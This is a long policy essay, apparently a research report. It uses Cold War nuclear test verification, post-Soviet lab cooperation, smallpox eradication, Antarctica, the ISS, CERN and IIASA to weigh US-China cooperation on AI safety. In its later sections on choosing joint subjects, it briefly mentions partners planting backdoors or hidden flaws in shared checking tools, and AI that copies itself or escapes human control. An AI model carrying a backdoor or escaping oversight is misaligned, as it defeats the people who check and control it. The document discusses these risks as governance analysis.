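The accusations of Soviet cheating came largely from a calibration problem. Seismologists work out an explosion's yield, or power, from the strength of its tremor, using a formula based on explosions of known yield. Evernden and Marsh (1987) explained that the United States had published enough yields to produce a good formula for Nevada. The rock in Kazakhstan weakens seismic waves less. Amramina and Pilipenko report that an explosion there should produce waves more than twice as strong as the same explosion in Nevada.

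Suppose, for simplicity, that seismic waves grow in proportion to yield. An analyst who applied the Nevada formula to a legal 100-kiloton test in Kazakhstan would get more than 200 kilotons and conclude that Moscow had broken the treaty. Some American seismologists had argued for years that the alleged violations were errors of this kind. Others, mostly with ties to government, said the Soviets had exceeded the limit several times.

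Measuring a few explosions by an independent method, such as CORRTEX, would help settle the matter. Siegfried Hecker, who directed the Los Alamos weapons laboratory at the time, describes CORRTEX in a Nuclear Museum interview. Technicians lower a coaxial cable, the kind that carries television signals, into the hole with the bomb. When the bomb explodes, the shock wave crushes the cable, and instruments record how fast it shortens. A more powerful explosion shortens it faster.

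Each government preferred the verification method that suited it. The Soviets wanted to rely on seismographs thousands of miles from the explosion, which would keep foreigners away from their test site. American officials said these were not accurate enough and wanted CORRTEX, which requires inspectors at the site. The Los Angeles Times reported in *Nevada A-Blast Set--and Soviet Scientists Have Front-Row Seat* that the Soviets agreed to reconsider if CORRTEX proved "non-intrusive", meaning it would measure a bomb's power without revealing how the bomb was built. According to Amramina and Pilipenko, CORRTEX was also ineffective below about 75 kilotons, so it was little use for policing a complete ban. They say most seismologists believed the administration was promoting it to delay such a ban.

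In December 1987, the two governments agreed to try both methods on each other's bombs, in what they called the Joint Verification Experiment. In January, Soviet visitors toured the Nevada test site, including a trailer full of CORRTEX instruments. The foreign ministers signed the detailed agreement at the end of May, and soon 34 American technicians were at the Soviet test site preparing. The first explosion took place in Nevada on 17 August 1988 and the second at Semipalatinsk on 14 September. Troy Wade, who took part in the negotiations, recalled in the Nevada Test Site Oral History Project's *Interview with Troy Wade* (2004) that both delegations included intelligence agents and that the visitors' presence made workers at the Nevada site uneasy.

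On the day of the second explosion, the White House said that CORRTEX had proved effective and non-intrusive (Reagan Library, 1988). Sykes and Ekstrom (1989), in *Comparison of Seismic and Hydrodynamic Yield Determinations*, combined measurements of two kinds of seismic wave from the Soviet explosion and calculated a yield of 113 kilotons, well below the limit. They used calibration curves from before the experiment, which tested the seismic method harder than fitting a curve to the result afterwards would have.

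Soviet and American specialists then used the new measurements to reassess earlier explosions and concluded that tests at Semipalatinsk had never exceeded 150 kilotons, according to Amramina and Pilipenko. Both authors belong to the institute that ran the Soviet half of the 1986 project, so they are not neutral. But in 1989 Soviet scientists also published the yields of some past tests, and Ringdal (1989) could compare those figures with recordings from Norway.

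A new protocol to the treaty followed in June 1990. It allowed inspections at explosions and the use of three of the testing country's seismic stations, so each side got something it wanted. The treaty was ready for ratification that year, 16 years after it was signed.

The two governments' official experiment had origins separate from NRDC's private project. In April 1986, a month before NRDC signed its agreement, Reagan invited the Soviets to see CORRTEX. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment* traces the experiment to talks between governments in Geneva and to the thaw under Gorbachev. The private stations still probably made foreign scientists near a test site seem less outlandish.

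### Weapons laboratories after the Soviet collapse

Viktor Mikhailov, who led the Soviet technical team in Nevada, thought meeting American nuclear physicists mattered more than the measurements. Those acquaintances became useful when the Soviet Union collapsed at the end of 1991. Russia was left with tens of thousands of nuclear weapons, more than a million kilograms of material that could fuel bombs, and hundreds of thousands of nuclear workers in a failing economy. Americans now worried less about an attack than about theft, or about unpaid scientists joining another country's bomb programme.

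In February 1992, less than two months after the Soviet collapse, the US and Russian governments approved visits between the directors of their weapons laboratories. The two Russian directors went to Livermore and Los Alamos. Hecker recalls in CISAC's *Nuclear cooperation essential* that he and his colleague John Nuckolls went to the once-secret cities of Sarov and Snezhinsk. The scientists began with basic research, which carried less risk of exposing weapon secrets, and then used those contacts to work on protecting nuclear material.

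Some of what they exchanged was practical. At a workshop in Sarov in 2000, a Russian engineer told a mixed audience that nuclear weapons stink when people take them apart. They can smell of rotten eggs, according to CISAC's *U.S.-Russian teamwork kept nuclear weapons safe*. People learn such things by dismantling bombs, which helps explain why the laboratories needed workshops and visits as well as documents.

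In his *Epilogue* to *Doomed to Cooperate* (2016), a book by American and Russian scientists, Hecker reports that nobody stole or sold a Russian nuclear weapon, there were no serious nuclear accidents, little material went missing, and only limited expertise leaked abroad. He adds that neither side compromised its national security information. Better security at Russian sites and help with moving and dismantling weapons must have contributed. But Hecker helped lead the work, and his list consists mostly of disasters that did not happen. Russian guards, police and scientists were also trying to prevent them, so nobody can say how many would have occurred without the Americans.

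The cooperation had been weakening for about a decade before Russia's conflict with Ukraine began in February 2014. After that, the US and Russian governments refused to authorise meetings between their weapons scientists. Washington was willing to continue work on nuclear security but held back joint work on science and nuclear energy. Moscow still wanted that work but had lost interest in security work on its own nuclear complex. Hecker thinks each government treated the work the other valued as a favour to the other side.

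Cooperation between the United States and Russia on securing nuclear materials ended in December 2014. In the autumn of 2016, Russia suspended an agreement under which each country would dispose of 34 tonnes of plutonium, and ended two others, on research reactors and on joint science. Hecker (2016) lists Vladimir Putin's conditions for better relations, which had little to do with securing plutonium. They included fewer NATO forces in eastern Europe, the repeal of American sanctions on Russian officials, and compensation for other sanctions.

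Laboratory cooperation collapsed in a political crisis after two decades, when the two governments stopped using the agreements they had signed. Two joint efforts to reduce dangers in other countries did better. The governments worked together on the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, and in late 2016 they were still helping third countries convert Russian-built reactors to safer fuel.

### Does complexity make sharing hard?

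Part of this history supports Ding. The idea of a lock passed easily between enemies, but improving security across Russia's nuclear complex took years of joint work. His China cases look even more discouraging now. China and the United States opened a joint centre for nuclear security outside Beijing in 2016, but NTI (2026) reports that strategic competition has since derailed their official work on nuclear security. Private experts from both countries still met at the centre in July 2026.

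Seismology fits his explanation less well. Telling a small bomb from an earthquake is difficult, and the instruments were complicated, yet scientists from hostile countries had a station running in six weeks. They could do so because seismologists had already published much of the method and because a tremor reveals little about a bomb's design. CORRTEX was simpler in principle, essentially a cable and a clock, but the governments took far longer to agree on it because someone had to put the cable next to a bomb.

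In these cases, the difficulty depended more on what a partner would get to see than on how hard the technology was to teach. This is consistent with Ding's argument, since he also stresses the risk of exposing sensitive information, but it changes which AI projects look promising. Rivals might easily share a complicated statistical method for scoring safety tests if researchers have already published it, but find it impossible to arrange even ten minutes with the internal logs of an unreleased model.

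The role of trust is also less clear than Ding's argument suggests. Evgeny Avrorin, who was scientific director at Snezhinsk, said the two sides built trust step by step during the Joint Verification Experiment rather than starting with it. Evidence from the 1990s can't settle this, because by then trust, Russian need and American fear had all increased together.

### Habits that recur

The successful projects turned a political quarrel into a question that both sides could answer by measurement. Physicists could measure the power of an explosion with two instruments and compare the results, while diplomats could argue forever about whether Moscow was honest. For AI, "Does this test reliably show whether a model can break into a company's network?" is a better place to start than "Is the other side reckless?" because two teams could work on it.

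Experts carried out the projects and often kept them going, but they needed official permission. NRDC needed approval from only a few people in Moscow, but the State Department delayed the other half of its project by refusing visas. Reciprocal visits mattered because when each side can put its own instruments in the other's country, neither has to trust the other's readings.

Settling the form of the data early also helped. The Group of Scientific Experts defined its two levels of data and practised exchanging them before there was a treaty. NRDC and the Soviet Academy agreed within five months to build a computer network linking all six stations with their laboratories and offices. AI laboratories would need the same kind of groundwork. An American and a Chinese laboratory might each report that a model completed 40% of a set of hacking tasks, but the figures would be hard to compare if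 one allowed a single attempt and the other allowed ten.

The projects took very different amounts of time:

| Project | Decision | In use | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| First station in Kazakhstan | 28 May 1986 | Mid-July 1986 | About 6 weeks |
| Stations around the Nevada test site | 28 May 1986 | Early 1988 | About 20 months |
| Joint Verification Experiment | December 1987 | 17 August 1988 | About 8 months |
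| Worldwide seismic monitoring at full scale | July 1976 | January 1995 | More than 18 years |

The short times are a little misleading, because seismologists had spent decades developing the methods that NRDC's team used in Kazakhstan. Researchers who must invent a way to check AI systems will not have that advantage.

### Where the comparison breaks down

The American and Soviet governments owned the bombs and the test sites, and could open them. Companies own most frontier models, so the American or Chinese government would have to persuade or compel them to admit a foreign evaluator. The companies also have commercial secrets to protect from each other as well as from a foreign state.

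Nuclear explosions shake the ground, even when a country wants to keep a test secret. Instruments hundreds of kilometres away detected a 10-tonne blast. A company can train a dangerous model or skip a promised safety test without producing a comparable signal, so AI verification has to start by creating evidence that others can check.

Participants wrote much of this history, and people seldom write memoirs about efforts that failed. Without a count of all the failed attempts, a handful of successes cannot show how often cooperation between rivals works. The failures include the 1958 monitoring network, which nobody built, and the Baruch Plan, an early American proposal for international control of nuclear technology that the Soviet Union rejected as unfair. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* cites a similar doubt about AI, that a broad agreement is unlikely until the major powers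 share an understanding of what stability would mean and why restraint would help them.

Timing may matter most, since the stations, the Joint Verification Experiment and the first laboratory visits all date from 1986 to 1992, when Gorbachev was changing Soviet policy or the Soviet state had just collapsed. A government that copies these methods when relations are worse may get much slower results. The Americans shared the idea of the lock, and the Group of Scientific Experts began its work, without any such upheaval, but both efforts required less of the two governments. The first took only a conversation, and the second involved exchanging data that revealed little about weapons.

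## Learning from civil science that continued or stopped under political tension

Rivals have also worked together on diseases, space stations and particle physics, where governments have fewer secrets to protect than in weapons research. Some of this work continued through wars, and some shrank or stopped. Anyone who studies only the projects that lasted may credit their success to features that the failed projects also had.

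### Smallpox

In May 1958, Viktor Zhdanov, the Soviet deputy health minister, asked the World Health Organization (WHO) to eradicate smallpox worldwide. The Soviet Union had stayed away from the organisation for ten years. *A Pox on Your Narrative* (Manela, 2010) describes a practical motive. The Soviets had ended the disease at home by 1936, but travellers still brought in hundreds of cases a year, many across the borders with Iran and Afghanistan. Zhdanov argued that one worldwide campaign would cost less than vaccinating people forever, and he offered 25 million doses of vaccine a year.

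The United States showed little interest. It was paying for a WHO campaign against malaria that gave the Soviets no role. For several years the smallpox programme had at most $200,000 a year, one medical officer in Geneva and four staff in the field.

By the mid-1960s, the malaria campaign was failing because mosquitoes had become resistant to DDT. Smallpox looked easier to eradicate, since it has no animal host and almost everyone who can spread it has visible symptoms. The Vietnam War was damaging America's reputation in poorer countries, and President Lyndon Johnson wanted a cheap, uncontroversial way to show goodwill. In May 1965 he said that the United States was ready to help end smallpox by 1975.

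The full campaign to eradicate smallpox began in 1967, when the disease was killing about two million people a year, and succeeded in 1977. The Soviet Union gave nearly 1.7 billion of the roughly 2 billion vaccine doses. The United States directly gave $25 million of the $98 million cost and was the largest donor to the WHO, which paid for much of the rest.

Either country could have crippled the campaign by holding back its vaccine or its money. Manela thinks it lasted partly because leaders in both capitals approved it and then took little notice. Mid-level officials ran it, above all Donald Henderson, an American on loan to the WHO, and his Soviet counterpart Dmitry Venediktov. The WHO gave them neutral ground and took credit that neither superpower would have given the other. When some of the Soviet vaccine had quality problems, Henderson told his staff to resolve them and never discuss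 them in public. He later recalled only one political quarrel, over quoting the dissident writer Aleksandr Solzhenitsyn in the final report. Manela's archival research shows a more fragile relationship than Henderson remembered, and *Re-assessing the Foundations* (Bhattacharya and Campani, 2020) describes intense diplomatic negotiations over the original decision.

### A weapon made from the same virus

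While the Soviet Union was donating vaccine, it was developing smallpox as a weapon. In 1971, ten people caught the disease in Aralsk, a port on the Aral Sea, and three died. The Soviet government did not report the outbreak, and few outsiders knew of it until *The 1971 Smallpox Epidemic in Aralsk, Kazakhstan* (Tucker and Zilinskas, 2002) published a translation of the official Soviet report. An accompanying analysis argued that the first patient was infected on the deck of a research ship that passed about 15 kilometres from an island where the military tested biological weapons.

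Experts disagreed about parts of that analysis. Henderson called it flawed and saw no sign of an unusually dangerous strain, but he accepted the outbreak as further evidence that the Soviets had worked on a smallpox weapon. According to another commentary, a scientist from Moscow's Institute of Viral Preparations helped investigate the outbreak. The institute was one of the two main laboratories that examined specimens for the WHO campaign.

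Soviet leaders approved a huge expansion of their biological weapons programme at the end of 1971, according to *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg, 2014). A few months later they signed the treaty banning such weapons, after American and Soviet negotiators had removed on-site inspection from the British draft. Ken Alibek, who worked in the programme, claims in his memoir *Biohazard* that it stockpiled dozens of tons of plague and smallpox. His figures are hard to check, but several specialists accept that the weapons existed.

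Years of good relations between the health officials did not expose any of this. Western governments did not learn much about it until October 1989, when the director of a Soviet weapons laboratory defected. The campaign's success also made the weapon more dangerous, because countries stopped vaccinating once the disease was gone.

The campaign was still worthwhile because smallpox was killing so many people. But a state can work sincerely to remove a danger while preparing to use it against its partner. Neither government would therefore learn anything about the other's military cyber programme from joint work against criminals who use AI for cyberattacks.

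### Antarctica

During the International Geophysical Year, from July 1957 to December 1958, scientists from more than 60 countries made coordinated measurements of the Earth. Twelve of those countries, including the United States and the Soviet Union, were active in Antarctica, and in December 1959 they signed the Antarctic Treaty. The treaty bans military bases and nuclear explosions there and sets territorial claims aside without settling them. The signatories can send observers to inspect any station at any time. Britain and Argentina, whose claims overlap, stayed in the treaty when they fought over the Falkland Islands in 1982.

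Written rules helped scientific cooperation in Antarctica, but so did the low stakes. Nobody had found anything there worth fighting over, and an arms race would have been expensive for everyone.

Political rivalry also affected other parts of the International Geophysical Year. The Soviet Union launched Sputnik as part of its contribution, which led the United States to speed up its own satellite programme. The People's Republic of China withdrew because Taiwan was taking part.

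### Two responses to the invasion of Ukraine

Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 put two of the world's largest scientific projects under strain, and they responded very differently.

The International Space Station kept flying. SpacePolicyOnline's *Russia Agrees to ISS Operations, Seat-Swaps, Through 2030* explains that its American and Russian segments depend on each other and that at least one person from each country must be aboard to operate them. Later in 2022 the two space agencies agreed to carry members of each other's crews without payment. In July 2026 Russia agreed to stay through 2030, two years longer than it had promised. The two countries also have a joint programme to wind down the station's flights in late 2030, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia and U.S. Agree to Extend ISS Operations Through 2030* (2026).

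The ISS partners depend on each other but do not always agree. In June 2026, five of the seven crew members sheltered in an American capsule because of air leaks in a Russian tunnel, while the other two prepared to make repairs. The Russians eventually settled for more sealant, and the agencies still disagree about how serious the leaks are. The dependence is also temporary, because Russia plans to launch the first part of its own station in 2028, and its space chief wants the ISS's retirement to fit that schedule, according to TASS's *ISS partners decide to extend station operations until 2030*.

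CERN, the European particle-physics laboratory near Geneva, cut off Russian institutes after Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022. Its council suspended Russia's observer status within two weeks. In December 2023 it decided to let Russia's cooperation agreement lapse, citing the war, as Physics Today's *With no end in sight for the war in Ukraine* (2024) reports. CERN explained that the agreement renewed automatically every five years unless one side gave six months' notice. It ended on 30 November 2024, 33 months after the invasion.

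CERN could manage without the Russians. A spokesman quoted by the Pakistani newspaper Dawn said the decision affected fewer than 500 of the about 17,000 scientists who work with the laboratory. Although CERN is international, it was not neutral ground for this dispute, because its council represents its member governments, most of them European, and Russia was never a member.

CERN's council kept some links when it ended cooperation with Russia. Its resolution, quoted in World Nuclear News' *CERN's decision to end cooperation with Russian scientists criticised by Moscow*, exempted Russian scientists who work for institutes in other countries. The council also kept its agreement with the Joint Institute for Nuclear Research (JINR), an international laboratory in Dubna, near Moscow, according to CERN's *Support to MPAs who are affiliated to JINR*. But earlier restrictions still applied. Meduza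 (2024) reports that the two laboratories had cancelled joint conferences, ended each other's observer status and barred each other's scientists from their councils and committees.

A third project shows that dependence alone does not protect cooperation. The European Space Agency stayed in the space station partnership, but in 2022 it ended its work with Russia on a Mars rover that needed a Russian rocket and landing platform. Ending that work delayed the rover by years, whereas a sudden split on the space station could have endangered the crew.

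### When the American government stopped paying

The International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA), near Vienna, brought together scientists from both sides of the Cold War to study subjects such as energy and the environment. According to IIASA, the United States, the Soviet Union and ten other countries signed its charter in October 1972, after six years of effort that began under US President Lyndon Johnson and Soviet Premier Alexei Kosygin.

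Scientific academies ran the institute, but governments supplied most of its budget. Early in its first term, the Reagan administration cancelled the American contribution of $2.3 million, which matched the Soviet one. It also pulled the National Academy of Sciences out and persuaded Britain to leave, according to environmental scientist Donella Meadows, who wrote that she had spent five years trying to understand the decision.

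The American Academy of Arts and Sciences, a private body, then took over the US membership and raised money from private donors for about a decade, according to the Academy's *International Institute of Applied Systems Analysis*. The Soviet Union and other members stayed, so the institute never had to rely on American donations alone.

Private money kept an American seat at the institute open while official support returned in steps. The National Science Foundation, a US government agency, recommended a grant of $455,000 for the institute's research, and the State Department agreed in March 1988. In December 1989 a new president decided that the institute deserved continued American support. Full government funding resumed in 1992, after the Cold War ended, and the institute still operates.

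### Agreements that leave AI out

The US-China science and technology agreement dates from 1979 and gives the two governments a legal framework for joint research. Renewing it used to be fairly routine. But in August 2023 the governments extended it by only six months, and they did so again in February 2024, according to Han and Razdan. They signed a five-year renewal on 13 December 2024, backdated to 27 August.

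The new version covers only basic research. *Sino-U.S. Tech Pact Renewed*, an article in a Chinese state magazine (Lan, 2024), lists climate, oceanography, geology, and influenza and air-quality data among the remaining subjects. An American official quoted by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024) gave earthquake sensor data as an example.

Both sides describe AI as outside the US-China science and technology agreement. McKenzie's *US and China Narrow Scope of S&T Cooperation Agreement* (2024) reports that the agreement explicitly excludes work related to developing critical and emerging technologies. Lan and the Associated Press's *U.S. updates science pact with PRC to reflect security threats* both name AI among these technologies.

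An official worried about capability spillover would hesitate to approve a joint test of an AI model for dangers, even though a lawyer might argue that testing a model is different from developing one. The exclusion only stops government agencies from using this framework for AI safety research. Universities can still work together, and the two governments can set up a separate arrangement, as they did with their AI dialogue.

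NASA faces a stricter rule. Since 2011, American spending laws have barred it from using federal money for bilateral work with China unless Congress approves or the agency certifies that the work poses no security risk. A bill in the current Congress would put a similar presumption against cooperation into a separate law, with exceptions that require certification and consultation with the FBI, according to PolicyRisk's *Frank Wolf Space Security Act*. Under such rules, an official has to certify that cooperation is safe and take the blame if it isn't. China has meanwhile built its own space station, so neither country depends on the other to keep its crews alive.

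### Does science improve relations?

In most of these cases, the political change came before the scientific cooperation. People who want money for joint science often claim that it will bring governments closer, but if that is true, relations should tend to improve after the cooperation starts.

The Soviet Union proposed the smallpox campaign after its premier, Nikita Khrushchev, adopted a policy of "peaceful coexistence" with the West. CSIS's *Smallpox Eradication* says that both détente (the later easing of Cold War tension) and rivalry for influence drove the United States and the Soviet Union to cooperate. Newsday describes how an earlier political thaw also helped American and Soviet scientists work together on a polio vaccine in the 1950s.

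Successful scientific cooperation did little to improve political relations afterwards. By the time the WHO certified the end of smallpox in 1980, détente had collapsed and Soviet troops were in Afghanistan. Political leaders created IIASA to build bridges between East and West, but a later American government abandoned it. The United States and China have had a science agreement since 1979, through periods of both good and bad relations.

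Cold War relations might have been even worse without this work, but there is no way to test that. Antarctica is the best case for optimism, because cooperation among scientists helped produce a treaty that kept weapons off the continent, though the peace did not extend much beyond it.

The weaker claim, that scientific cooperation can survive bad relations, holds for smallpox eradication, Antarctica and the space station, but not for the Russian institutes at CERN. On this evidence, politicians tend to start joint science when relations improve or when they want to look generous, and it continues after their goodwill fades only if stopping it would be damaging or nobody bothers to stop it. Advocates of joint AI safety research would be wise to promise safer AI rather than better relations between rivals.

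### What kept the work going

| Case | Political shock | Who could stop it | What protected it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallpox eradication | The Vietnam War and wars in countries with smallpox | Moscow, by withholding vaccine; Washington, by withholding money | Neutral host, low visibility, contributions the other side needed | Finished in 1977 |
| Antarctic science | The Cold War; the Falklands War | Any signatory, for its own part | Treaty, low stakes | Continues |
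| International Space Station | Invasion of Ukraine | Either government, at risk to crew and station | Mutual physical dependence | Due to end in late 2030 |
| IIASA | Hostility from the Reagan administration | Each government, for its own share | Neutral host, other members' money, private American funding | Survived; full US funding resumed in 1992 |
| CERN and Russian institutes | Invasion of Ukraine | CERN's member governments | A five-year agreement, which only delayed the end | Ended in November 2024 |
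| CERN and JINR | Invasion of Ukraine | CERN's member governments | Probably JINR's international status | Continues with restrictions |
| US-China science agreement | Technological rivalry | Either government | Uncontroversial subjects | Renewed to August 2029 without AI |
| NASA and China | Fear of losing technology | US Congress | Very little | Barred, with narrow exceptions |

These cases are all well known, so they are a poor sample. CSIS counts seven attempts to eradicate a human disease, and only the smallpox campaign has succeeded. A historian writing in early 1965 would have called the smallpox campaign a failure too. The most common failures may be projects that scientists never proposed because they expected a refusal, which leave no records to study.

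The effect of low visibility is especially hard to judge. It may have protected the smallpox campaign, but it could equally have let an official cancel the work without anyone objecting.

### Which protections AI safety work can use

Private funding is the easiest to copy. IIASA lost only $2.3 million a year in American funding, and donors could spend that much on meetings, salaries and a shared set of tests. But donors cannot buy access to a company's unreleased models, and a government can still refuse visas or forbid exports.

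International organisations and countries such as Singapore also offer neutral hosts, but it matters who votes on a host's decisions. CERN's Council, where Russia had no vote, ended its cooperation agreement with Russia in 2024. An American-Chinese project is much safer with a host where both countries have equal standing and neither one's allies can expel the other.

Keeping AI safety cooperation out of public view will be harder, since presidents now discuss AI at summits. Duller parts, such as agreeing on what an accident report should contain, might still escape attention. Hardly anyone noticed when the American government published the renewed science agreement in April 2025, according to CSIS's *The U.S.-China Science and Technology Cooperation Agreement Is Not Yet Obsolete*.

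AI safety partners don't depend on each other the way the space station's partners do, because most of their work produces software and data that each can copy and use alone. The smallpox campaign suggests a more modest form of dependence, in which each side keeps supplying things the other needs. For example, a Chinese laboratory could write new tests in Chinese every month while an American one wrote them in English. Tests lose their value once developers have trained models on the questions, so a partner that left would keep its copies but soon need new ones.

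No treaty protects joint AI safety research, and one as strong as the Antarctic Treaty looks unlikely while the stakes are so high. Negotiators can still decide whether an agreement continues or lapses if nobody acts. The US-China science agreement had to be signed again to continue, which gave opponents more than a year to argue over it. CERN's agreement renewed automatically unless a party gave notice, and Russian institutes kept working there for almost three years after Russia invaded Ukraine. An AI research agreement could also renew automatically, with a notice period long enough for scientists to finish their current tests.

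## Choosing subjects on which rivals can work together

The United States and China kept earthquakes and influenza in their science agreement and left AI out. But "AI safety" is too broad to accept or reject as a whole. Agreeing on what counts as an AI accident reveals almost nothing to a rival, while jointly testing whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon might reveal a lot. People planning joint work need a way to tell such subjects apart.

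### Four risks in four areas

Universities and companies already have rules for working with foreign partners. They check names against sanctions lists, for instance, and look up which goods need an export licence. Bucknall and colleagues think these rules take too little account of how technologies differ, so they propose four questions about any joint project on AI safety:

- Would it advance the most capable AI in the world, including its dangerous abilities?
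- Would it help the rival catch up?
- Would it expose secrets about other sensitive technology, such as the weak points of a power grid?
- Would it give a partner an opening to cause harm, for example by planting a backdoor?

The first two questions are both about capability spillover. In the Armstrong model, spillover does harm only if it shortens the lead, but a government may also dislike a gain that both sides share, because it would rather have the new ability to itself.

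Bucknall and colleagues then graded four areas of research against these risks:

| Area | Advances the frontier | Helps the rival | Exposes secrets | Openings for harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
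| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |

Verification is a good subject for rivals to work on together because it checks a claim that somebody has already made. Checking a company's claim that it trained a model on a particular dataset only confirms or refutes the claim, whereas finding out what data the company used would reveal something new. The two sides can also agree in advance what they will check. Under the Open Skies Treaty, countries let each other's aircraft photograph their territory, but only with certified sensors of a fixed resolution. Some risk remains, since an inspector who counts chips in a data centre also sees how its owner guards it, and a partner who helps build a checking tool could hide a flaw in it and use that flaw to cheat. The builders can reduce the second risk by publishing the code and paying outsiders to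 find flaws.

Protocols are written procedures, such as the steps a company should take when a model turns out to be dangerous. They mostly record what both sides already know, so writing them together gives away few secrets. The main danger is political, since governments and companies sometimes bend international standards to their own advantage. Bucknall and colleagues give a Chinese example from telecommunications but consider such misuse the exception.

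Infrastructure is riskier because computers and software can serve many purposes. A partner could use a shared computing cluster for something harmful, although hiding the work would be harder on a machine that both sides use. Sharing testing software such as Inspect, which the British institute developed, probably gives away much less.

Evaluations are a difficult subject for rivals to work on together because methods for testing a model can also improve it. Testers use techniques called elicitation to draw out a model's best performance. One early technique was to tell the model to think step by step. This improved results on many tasks, and some developers later built the instruction into their products. Scores on a dangerous task can also help someone who wants to build that ability. A serious test of biological or cyber dangers contains specialist knowledge that a government may want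 to keep secret. Tests for bias or false statements avoid most of these problems.

Bucknall and colleagues conclude that verification and protocols are easier subjects for rivals than infrastructure and evaluations, though they don't advise against the harder two. The four areas are broad. Sharing Inspect, which counts as infrastructure, looks safer than letting foreign inspectors into a data centre for verification, even though infrastructure gets worse grades. The grades are also judgements. No author lists a Chinese affiliation, and a Chinese assessor might grade those inspections more harshly.

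### What the method leaves out

Bucknall and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study the benefits of working together in each area. Their ranking can mislead anyone who forgets this, because considering risk alone would favor having no joint project.

A subject can be low-risk for rivals and of little value for the same reason. Both sides already know what goes into a protocol, so writing one together is safe, but they may not learn much about making a model safer. A shared protocol can still be useful, since two governments that define an accident in the same way can compare their accident reports. Sharing an evaluation is riskier because one side knows something the other doesn't, but the other side can learn more from it.

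A subject is suitable only if each government expects to gain by its own assessment, because what benefits one side can harm the other. Former American officials say that AI safety talks give Washington insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities, according to Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*. An official in Beijing would consider the same insight a leak.

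### What the two countries' documents have in common

One way to look for shared interests is to read what each country has written for its own people. In *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) collected 44 documents in April 2024, 30 Chinese and 14 American. The documents included regulations, technical standards, draft laws and company reports. The researchers left out international declarations because governments write those for foreigners.

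Researchers fluent in both languages read the documents line by line and marked 430 passages about an AI risk or a way of governing AI. Two authors then separately judged how far the two countries agreed on each subject, and resolved any differences between their ratings by discussion. "Strong" overlap meant that most or all of the passages agreed, "moderate" meant partial agreement with important differences, and "weak" meant that the two countries mostly saw the issue differently.

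Only two risks showed strong overlap: AI systems that work unreliably, and users who can't find out enough about the systems they deal with. Among ways of governing AI, the strong overlaps were using AI to improve safety and bringing companies, scientists and officials together. These subjects are fairly uncontroversial, and two governments could discuss them without a summit.

Dangerous capabilities got a moderate grade for overlap, as did weak cybersecurity, bias, model evaluations and outside audits. But the grade for dangerous capabilities combines several subjects. Overlap was quite strong on AI that helps people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It was much weaker on AI that persuades people, copies itself or escapes human control, which American documents discussed far more.

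Even on weapons, China and the United States were looking for different things. A Chinese state-linked institute classified hazardous chemicals as illegal content, alongside gambling and pornography, and tested what models write about them. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI was more concerned with whether a model makes a weapon easier to build than it already is with the internet. A 2024 version of a Chinese safety standard mentioned chemical and biological weapons, but a later draft dropped the reference.

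The study is dated, because 161 of its 189 American passages came from the executive branch, many of them from Biden's order, which Trump has rescinded. Newer evidence suggests Chinese interest has grown. A column in Jewish World Review, citing the research group Concordia AI, reports that the monthly number of Chinese papers on frontier AI safety rose by about 60% between June 2025 and April 2026. GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026) also describes the major powers as starting to agree on the most catastrophic dangers. But researchers' papers are not government policy, and a government can worry about a danger without wanting to discuss it with a rival.

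Siddiqui and colleagues also warn that common ground doesn't show where talks would be most valuable. Two governments that agree completely may have little to tell each other. Moderate overlap may be more promising, because the governments would have a shared worry to discuss and different methods to exchange. The recommendations partly follow this reasoning. The governments would discuss how to test for dangers to national security and how to keep advanced AI from non-state groups, while technical standards bodies would handle ordinary product safety.

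### What experienced negotiators consider feasible

Jay Kimmel, a former American diplomat who is now a fellow at the research group GovAI, polled 13 people before the September 2026 summit. Seven were former US officials who had negotiated with China under Obama, Trump or Biden, and six were involved in unofficial dialogues or AI safety work. They rated 12 possible topics for government talks from 1 to 5 on feasibility (the chance of real progress) and value (the topic's importance for reducing serious risks).

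When Kimmel combined the two ratings, four topics led:

- AI that helps people cause chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive harm
- Biosecurity controls on AI models
- Risks from non-state groups
- Nuclear risk, where Biden and Xi had already agreed in November 2024 that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons

Kimmel thinks the first three did well because experts can discuss them technically and both governments mostly want the same outcome. Others close to the talks name similar subjects. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* lists hacking and biological weapons among the shared concerns before the leaders met in November. Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), an interview with R. David Edelman, who spent seven years in a Track 2 dialogue on AI and national security, covers the same two dangers.

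Both groups in the poll thought cooperation was valuable, but they disagreed about whether it would work. The former officials rated only two topics above 50% for feasibility: nuclear risk, and using new AI models to find and fix flaws in open-source software. The other group was more optimistic about almost everything, so biological threats came near the top of the combined ranking even though the former officials gave cooperation on them no better than an even chance.

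Experience biases both groups. Former officials remember years of failed talks, while people in Track 2 dialogues mostly meet Chinese experts who want to talk. But Kimmel asked about talks between governments, which the former officials know firsthand, so their doubts about feasibility probably deserve more weight. The safety specialists may be better judges of which dangers matter most.

The sample is also tiny. If one of the seven officials had rated a topic 5 instead of 2, the group's average would have risen by 0.43, which could easily change the order of two close topics. Kimmel found the officials among his professional contacts, and the other six through contacts and referrals. All the officials were American, so the poll doesn't show what Beijing considers feasible. It also doesn't independently confirm the document study, because Kimmel took some of the 12 topics from that study.

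### How much spillover to accept

A topic that both governments like may still require techniques that make AI more capable. Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, suggests as a rule of thumb that if a technique would make a model 25% safer and 2% more capable, Americans would probably want even their adversaries to use it. He applies this rule to exchanges about testing for dangerous abilities, such as discovering new pathogens, and suggests discussing testing more generally if the technical details are too risky.

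Weighing a project's safety benefits against its capability spillover is a sound idea, because a rule that allowed no spillover would exclude much of the useful technical work. The comparison is difficult to make, however, because safety and capability have no common unit, and people often have to decide before they know how much a project would add to either.

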